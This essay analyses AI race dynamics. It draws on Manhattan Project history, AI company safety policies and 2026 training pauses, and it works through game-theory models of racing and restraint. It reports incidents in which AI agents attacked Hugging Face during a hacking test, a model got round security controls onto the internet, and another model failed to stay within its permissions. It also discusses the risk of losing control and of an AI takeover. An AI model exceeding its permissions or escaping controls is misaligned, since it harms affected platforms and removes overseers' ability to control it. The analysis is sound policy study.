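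The Alsos team had gone to Europe to learn about German science, but it also came to treat the Soviet Union as a rival. Soon after the fighting ended, it entered a German town that Soviet troops were to occupy the next morning and took away a significant part of the world's radium without telling the Soviets. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* suggests that this may have been the first operation of the Cold War.

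Japan was still fighting when Germany surrendered in the spring of 1945, so the peace that August is a better test of whether the project would have stopped with no enemy left. In 1946 the United States exploded two more atomic bombs in the Pacific, and Teller was working on a hydrogen bomb.

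## Do AI developers and governments keep going because of whom they fear?

Rotblat wanted an atomic bomb only because Germany might build one. The founders of the leading AI companies have also said they worried about who would develop AI first, but they expected it to do a great deal of good too. They had a stand-alone incentive as well as a preemption incentive, so we can't infer from their going ahead how much they feared anyone. Events in 2026 are more informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for a time without any agreement that their rivals would do the same.

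### Why they say they started

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of his early emails with the company's founders. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In early 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won.

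Altman and Musk were writing privately, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with nothing to sell, so commercial motives explain less here than they would today. But Altman was also trying to interest Musk in a project, which gave him a reason to mention a rival that already worried Musk.

The founders soon feared one another too. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, Sutskever objected to a plan that could have given Musk that kind of power.

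Musk left OpenAI in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and that month he also registered his own AI company, xAI. At its launch in July he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. Altman had made much the same argument to him eight years earlier, and OpenAI was now one of xAI's main competitors.

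Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, puts more weight on governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a dilemma he and his co-founders have faced from the beginning. If they didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits, or it would end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but building it too fast would be reckless.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the company set out to build safe AI before somebody else could build unsafe AI. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says the aim was to show that careful development is possible and to make other companies copy it. He tells recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it.

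He also accepts that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up everyone else. So even a company that wanted only to set a good example would have a reason to stay near the lead, no matter which rivals were behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

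### Safety rules that depend on rivals

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system of safety levels in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind its progress. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

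GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's main justification as follows. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The concern about less responsible developers is the recklessness part of the stake. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

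The second justification that GovAI describes has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it could have to take expensive precautions or even pause, so it had a reason not to make that finding. A company without competitors would have had the same reason, since a pause would still cost it money.

The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had pushed for the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. The 2026 change therefore made an existing dependence on rivals more obvious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version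 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

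OpenAI's clause applies once a dangerous system is available, when withholding a similar one prevents less harm. Anthropic's argument applies earlier, because it concerns who will lead later. In the race models' terms, OpenAI is concerned with how much good its caution would do, and Anthropic with how much its caution would help a worse developer.

### Who held back in 2026?

OpenAI slowed down after an accident. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after one of them got round security controls and onto the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that month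 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

| Company | What it held back | What led to it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | Model's unauthorised internet access | Until it had more safeguards |
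| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training its next model | A stricter standard of its own | At least six weeks |

A developer can make such a pause without fearing its rivals any less. OpenAI had learned that its own systems were more dangerous than it thought, and in Tan's model a player that lowers its estimate of its own safety has less reason to go first. The pauses also followed public embarrassment. Still, they show that fear of losing does not always keep a leading developer going. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, adds that the company paused in September without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

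OpenAI had begun asking for a slower race before that second pause. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeal on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published his first essay on the subject. In it he used the phrase "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

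The essay was a considerable change of mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he had argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. When he called for a slowdown in September, he still thought those countries had to be kept from winning, but he now thought going fast was more dangerous than he had before. His fear of a rival therefore cannot by itself have determined whether he favored slowing down.

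His plan has three steps. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. This is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

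Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would slow down only so far because of China. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says he wants the lead over autocracies to be as large as possible, "to give us the breathing room we need". He also wants Washington to keep restricting exports of advanced AI chips. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

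Amodei's rivals mostly welcomed the first essay. Altman agreed with it and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the change would be worth its cost. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less keen. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

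### What did easing off cost?

Anthropic's delay is the better test of restraint because, according to the company, no accident or suspected accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

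*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. On Amodei's figures, the delay was much riskier against OpenAI or Google than against a Chinese developer.

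Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the company continued its smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time. But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

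Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* takes a sceptical view, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the products it was selling at the time arrived on schedule. Tech Trenches still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

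The share price is a poor guide to what investors thought the delay would cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, puts the day's rise at 16 per cent. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, and a broker had just recommended them. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

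An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, made in defence of the company's record, and nobody can observe how large the lead would have been without the delay.

Not all of Anthropic's competitors waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But OpenAI had also been holding back, and Anthropic knew it. The two companies had no formal agreement, but neither was slowing down while all its rivals were known to be going at full speed. A formal agreement to slow down might have broken the law against cartels, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked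 members of Congress whether it would be allowed.

### What governments say about each other

American officials have cited China as a reason not to slow down more consistently than the companies have. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that the United States could not afford to lose its lead. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

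Others doubt that the lead is so fragile. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks the argument misjudges what China can do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead if it slowed down.

In January 2026 the Trump administration was considering selling China chips only one generation behind the best, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If every month counts, Washington should be reluctant to sell China the chips it needs to catch up, though it might still want the income, or want to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Its willingness to consider the sales suggests that even people who used the fear of losing to China to argue against slowing down were weighing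 that fear against other aims.

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times six days after Amodei's first essay, argues that American AI companies called for a slowdown to preserve American dominance of the market. It points out that the companies were still expanding their computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. It also warns that such arguments create a real risk of confrontation. The article is not a statement of government policy. Amodei's plan gives some support to its view of the companies' motives, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps it short of chips.

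The United States and China did agree to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Within days, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

These positions are compatible if each government fears both an accident and the other's success. Neither side loses much of its lead by sharing news of an accident, but a side that slows down might.

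### Can fear be told apart from profit?

Profit is an obvious alternative explanation. Amodei has said that commercial competition makes it harder for companies to concentrate on safety. In a passage from his January essay, reproduced in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he predicts that the race between companies will intensify and gives legislation as the only solution. Quartz reads him as arguing that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to slow it down reliably.

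Critics also use profit to explain why the companies want to slow down. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. A company in front may welcome rules that make it harder for others to catch up, and Sacks had already accused Anthropic of this motive in 2025. The journalist Reed Albergotti adds that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable.

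These explanations may be right, but they make the profit motive hard to test. If a company that speeds up is said to be chasing profit and one that slows down is said to be protecting it, neither choice can be evidence against a profit motive. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation for another reason. He argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas AI regulation is a prominent political issue and much of the public distrusts the industry.

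Self-interest is easier to recognise when someone's opinion exactly matches their business interests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down, and his company would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models. An AI company also has an interest in saying that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. In both cases, the self-interest is a reason for caution but doesn't make the opinion wrong.

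A company that fears a particular rival should also treat that rival differently from others. Anthropic does this when it chooses customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that it refuses to serve firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted countries. Anthropic thus gives up revenue that it would accept from other customers, which concern about national security explains better than a wish for sales does. However, the ban also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models and helps the company's reputation in Washington.

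The history of the companies is harder to interpret. In 2015 the rival to beat was Google, and in 2026 Amodei's main worry was authoritarian states. Perhaps there were several dangerous rivals, one after another, but people who want to build AI anyway could also find a new rival to fear whenever they needed one. Altman has recently warned that one person or company could end up with too much power, a danger that doesn't depend on any particular rival. Every developer that might lose therefore has a reason to stay in the race, and the one that expects to win has a reason to hold back if it is willing to count itself among the dangers.

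Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic would go on building AI even if it feared no rival. He gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that the company would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. Without the fear of authoritarian states, he would still have the other two reasons, whereas Rotblat's only reason was fear of a rival.

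Rivals have a clearer effect on how much Anthropic is willing to slow down. The company now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks the longer wait is right, Anthropic is waiting about a fifth as long as it should, most likely because the others don't have to wait at all. Anthropic may also want to try a short delay before accepting a longer one. And we can't tell from the difference whether Amodei fears what a rival would do with powerful AI or only how many customers it would take.

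## Does the argument for racing against a feared rival hold up?

Amodei wants to slow down without letting authoritarian states win. Others who fear the same states conclude that their own side should go faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in a 2024 essay. He warned that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Later in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

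The strongest version of the argument assumes that a hostile or reckless rival is going to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and that nothing the leader does will stop it from trying. It also assumes that whoever builds such an AI first will keep the advantage, and that the leader is safer than its rival or would use the power better. The argument concludes that if the leader eases off, the danger of a disaster will be at least as great as before, and the rival will win.

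Aschenbrenner thought that racing could also help with safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of that lead on extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. He had little faith in treaties. He thought each country would be tempted to break the agreement because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", a line quoted in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with him.

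### Would each side race whatever the other did?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The model by Abraham and colleagues shows when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, being first is worth 100, being second is worth nothing, and a country that develops normally has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost. The tables list the United States' expected result first and China's second.

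With a shared cost of 20:

| | China develops normally | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US develops normally** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **US accelerates** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

With a shared cost of 50:

| | China develops normally | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US develops normally** | 50, 50 | −30, 30 |
| **US accelerates** | 30, −30 | 0, 0 |

The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma. The United States gains 10 by accelerating if China develops normally, and 30 if China accelerates. The second shows a *coordination game*, in which each country does best by doing what the other does. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the shared cost rises above 30, which is the 30-percentage-point gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning, 100.

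Tan reaches a different result because he looks only at the right-hand column, where China is already accelerating. In both tables, the United States then gains 30 by accelerating too. The shared loss cancels out in that column, as the disaster loss does in Tan's model.

Tan's model also covers only the final decision to deploy. Abraham and colleagues analyse a longer race as well, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose that the shared cost is 20 and that both countries develop normally until one cheats, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI arrives in the round when a country cheats, that country can expect 60 instead of 50. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, the country can expect only 30. Leaving aside any profits along the way, a country gains by cheating only if AGI has more than a two-in-three chance of arriving in that round.

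Two rivals could therefore hold back for years, even in a race that would be a prisoner's dilemma if they had to choose only once. Each would need to notice when the other cheated, and their restraint would become fragile when AGI seemed close, which is the stage Tan describes.

### Does fear of the rival change the game?

Hunter Ash, another defender of racing quoted in the essay, argues that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but with AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that waits may have nothing left to retaliate with. Ash thinks mutual restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

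*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a simple model with a much lower threshold than Ash's 50 per cent. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100, a disaster −900, and neither side building 0. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a side that breaks a pause can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so it does better to keep to the pause. At a 5 per cent risk it can expect 50, so it breaks the pause. The threshold is a 10 per cent risk. It would be 50 per cent only if a disaster were worth −100, as bad as winning is good.

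Some leaders might value winning that highly. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence could let at least the people making the decision live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the dividing line, because nobody wins while both sides pause, so a side that breaks the pause isn't preventing a rival's victory. But it does affect how much each side must trust the other to keep to the pause. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, with even odds of winning if both build, a side should keep to the pause as long as it thinks the other has less than a 56 per cent chance of breaking it. If losing were worth −200, that limit would fall to 45 per cent.

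Fear does more to undermine cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because one of the two countries always develops AGI. Even if both go slowly, the feared rival wins half the time. They don't consider a rival whose victory would do harm, but their formula allows for it. If being second is worth −100, the dividing line rises from 30 to 60, and the second table becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a particular rival is therefore a bigger obstacle to an agreement to go slowly than to an agreement not to build at all, which, while it lasts, prevents the outcome both sides dread.

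### Can racing make the rival race?

In a game where both sides choose once and at the same time, neither choice can influence the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a real rival would react. If the United States races, China may conclude that it has to race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs to allow for the dangers of a race and the doubtful benefits of winning one. In the revised version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does.

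But with these figures, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that one side's choice influences the other's, and on the extra benefits they expect from cooperation. Suppose that if the United States races, China has a 90 per cent chance of racing too. The United States then has an expected payoff of 1.2 from racing, and would do better to hold back if that cut China's chance of racing to below 60 per cent. The 60 per cent only illustrates how much influence restraint might need to have, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes.

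Their claim has some historical support. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production helped set off an American build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind. But a rival can react to a race only if it knows about it. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it could not have pushed Germany into building a bomb. The American government's AI plan, "Winning the Race", is public, so rivals can react to it.

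Restraint could instead encourage the rival to race. In the first of the two tables in Abraham and colleagues' model, China gains by accelerating when the United States doesn't. A laggard that had given up might try again if it saw the leader slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think nobody can be certain of that.

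### Is China racing?

The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In 2025 he found no support for the idea in Chinese leaders' public statements, or in what outsiders could see of China's investment and use of resources. He has since concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

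Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with him. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall still saw less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also noted that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat came from American technology companies, which benefit from it.

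There is some evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, such as an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The evidence for his view is also mostly public, and a country serious about winning might hide its programme, as the United States did in 1942. But a lack of evidence doesn't justify assuming the worst. Arthur Compton assumed that German physicists were keeping pace with his own when Germany had already dropped out of the race.

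The United States and China may be competing for different things. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may put more effort into getting businesses and the public to use them. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, President Xi has also spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, although the author is unsure how much to read into this.

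Even if China's government isn't racing, a Chinese company might build a dangerous system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI first. A company that only wants to sell a better product isn't racing by that definition, but it could still reach AGI first. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind. A leader deciding whether to ease off needs to know what its rivals would deploy while it waited, whatever their motives. The lack of a visible Chinese programme makes a sudden attempt to overtake less likely, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers would stop at a dangerous point.

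The leader could also face rivals in other countries. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Katzke and Futerman expect the cost of computing to limit the race for superintelligence to wealthy states that control data centres and chip factories. If they are right, the leader has few rivals at first, but more could emerge as the technology becomes cheaper.

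### Would the winner keep its advantage?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that would require a very large lead. Being one generation of AI ahead might not be enough to overwhelm a rival, though being 15 ahead might be. Catching up is also often easier than leading, because laggards can train their systems on the outputs of the leader's models or steal the models themselves. In 2025, the leading companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the best-equipped government spies.

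The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off computer networks. If he is right, China could lose the race and still deter an invasion.

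Supporters of racing reply that AI will soon speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could quickly become enormous. This is the best reason to think that winning would be decisive. But the faster AI improves itself, the harder it is to control, and a leader gains nothing from winning if it loses control of its system.

If winning isn't decisive, coming second does less harm and the leader has less at stake. The risk of war may not shrink as much. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same book, points out that a government may attack because it believes its rival is about to become unbeatable, even if that belief is wrong.

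### Does racing add more danger than it removes?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this, but argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The system would be decisive only if it improved very quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

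Rivals who understood how important superintelligence is would also have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before it was built. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that risk. The rivals could fail to see the importance of superintelligence, but then they would hardly be racing for it. The leader could keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals could believe they might win, but that requires a close race, which the leader could lose.

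A war may be less likely than this suggests. In their 2026 paper, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither China nor the United States would lightly attack a country with nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Katzke and Futerman give strong reasons to think racing is dangerous, but they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, and the leader still has to compare that danger with the danger of losing. It can do so using the enmity scale from the race models, where its own safe success is again worth 1, a disaster 0 and the rival's safe success 1 − e. Suppose the leader wins half the time if it eases off, and the risk of disaster is then 10 per cent whoever wins. If it races, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but the risk of disaster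 is higher.

| Leader's enmity | Expected result of easing off | Risk of disaster at which racing is no better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 44% |

A leader with an enmity of 0.5 should race if doing so keeps the risk below 25 per cent. The argument for racing is much weaker if the rival speeds up in response. If racing then raises the leader's chance of winning to only 55 per cent, the limit falls to about 13 per cent, barely above the risk from easing off. A leader that really was safer than its rival could accept more risk than the table shows, but the rival may believe that it is the safer one.

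Slowing down may also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 book, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another's progress. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, thinks speed is itself the danger, because competing companies already cut corners. The book's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely. If it does, a faster race would shorten the uncertain period but make it more dangerous while it lasted.

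### Would the leader use its lead well?

Supporters of racing say that faster progress also helps safety research, because it gives researchers more capable systems to study and use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of measuring how dangerous a system is, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Laws and international agreements also take years, however capable the AI is.

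Aschenbrenner answers that a leader with a big enough lead *can* safely stop. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is true only if the lead is large compared with the laggard's enmity. If racing doubled the lead but also frightened the laggard into doubling its enmity, the leader might be no safer than before.

Leaders sometimes give up part of their lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage. But those delays lasted weeks or months, not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. The US government, rather than the companies, might also decide how to use an American lead over China. Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall point out that the Trump administration has made dominance in AI its goal while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

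A lead could also make the leader more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. A country racing to build one would have to work quickly and secretly, giving the public little chance to object. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival. Americans could still reasonably prefer that risk to a Chinese victory, but it narrows the difference between the two outcomes and so reduces the hostility part of their stake.

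### Which facts would favour racing?

The Allies had a good case for racing when they decided in 1942 to build the atomic bomb. They were already at war with Germany, so the two sides could not have agreed to hold back. The project was secret, so it could not provoke a German one. A bomb could decide the war. Starting early did not commit anyone to the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because the scientists had time to check that risk first.

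A similar case for racing to AGI would need evidence that a particular rival was close to deploying a dangerous system and would not stop if the leader did. The leader's system would also have to keep the rival's system from doing harm, since otherwise racing would only add a second source of danger. The extra speed would have to improve the leader's chance of winning by more than it increased the risk of disaster.

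Restraint is the better choice if the rival is far behind or is mostly reacting to the leader. It is also better if spies can copy whatever the leader builds, because the leader's work would then also advance its rival. A high risk of disaster favours restraint as long as the rival might hold back too. If the rival will go ahead regardless, the choice depends on which of them would run the smaller risk.

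The right choice can change during a race. While AGI is still years away, a leader that slows down can speed up again if it finds that its rival has not slowed down too. Near the end, a leader that makes this mistake may not have time to recover, but racing is also most likely to cause a disaster then.

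## What would let a safety-minded leader ease off?

A leader that slows down risks letting its rival deploy first. In the earlier example, the prize is 100, a disaster would cost each side 1,000 and deploying costs 10. A is at a safety level of 0.8 and D is at 0.6. A does better to deploy now than to wait until it reaches 0.95 if it thinks D is more than 38 per cent likely to deploy in the meantime. To let A ease off, a remedy has to raise that 38 per cent threshold or make D less likely to deploy.

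### Making the rival safer

If A gave D methods that raised D's safety level to 0.8, the limit would rise from 38 to 70 per cent. But a safer D may also be more willing to deploy. If D's chance of deploying would be 30 per cent without A's help, A still gains by helping unless the help raises that chance above about 56 per cent.

Governments have given this kind of help even to enemies. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies when the United States helped other nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions. The United States shared basic methods with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and more complex ones with Russia from the mid-1990s. But it withheld complex methods from China in the 1990s, although an accident there could also have been a disaster for everyone.

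Ding's explanation is partly technical. A government can describe a simple safeguard, such as a lock that needs a code, in a speech or at a conference. A complex one takes know-how that is hard to write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together without revealing how their own weapons work. That requires trust, which comes from earlier cooperation.

AI developers would probably face the same difficulty. A leader can easily publish a test for dangerous behaviour, but teaching a rival to build safeguards into its training could take months of joint work, and each side's engineers would see things their employers wanted to keep secret. If the leader waits until the race is nearly over, it may not have time to build the working relationship this requires. The help could also speed D up, because a model that reliably does what its developers intend is a better product.

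### Promising how a victory would be used

Safety methods don't reduce hostility between rivals. If A fears what D would do with a working system, A needs some assurance about how D would use it, and D needs the same assurance about A. Reassuring D also helps A in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can take more precautions when the laggard fears it less.

The obstacle is that the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. Doubts about such promises could be dangerous long before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state is particularly likely to start a war to stop an adversary from getting AGI if the adversary can't credibly commit not to use AGI for domination.

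A promise about conduct during the race is easier to check. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

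A laggard's promise to drop out would let the leader be more careful. If the leader were certain that its only rival would drop out, it could be fully safe.

However, the promise applies only if OpenAI decides that the project ahead is safety-conscious and shares its values, and a rival it feared would not qualify. Two developers could both make this promise and keep racing, each sincerely believing that the other fell short. The Charter also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so a leader could not count on OpenAI's help until it had negotiated one.

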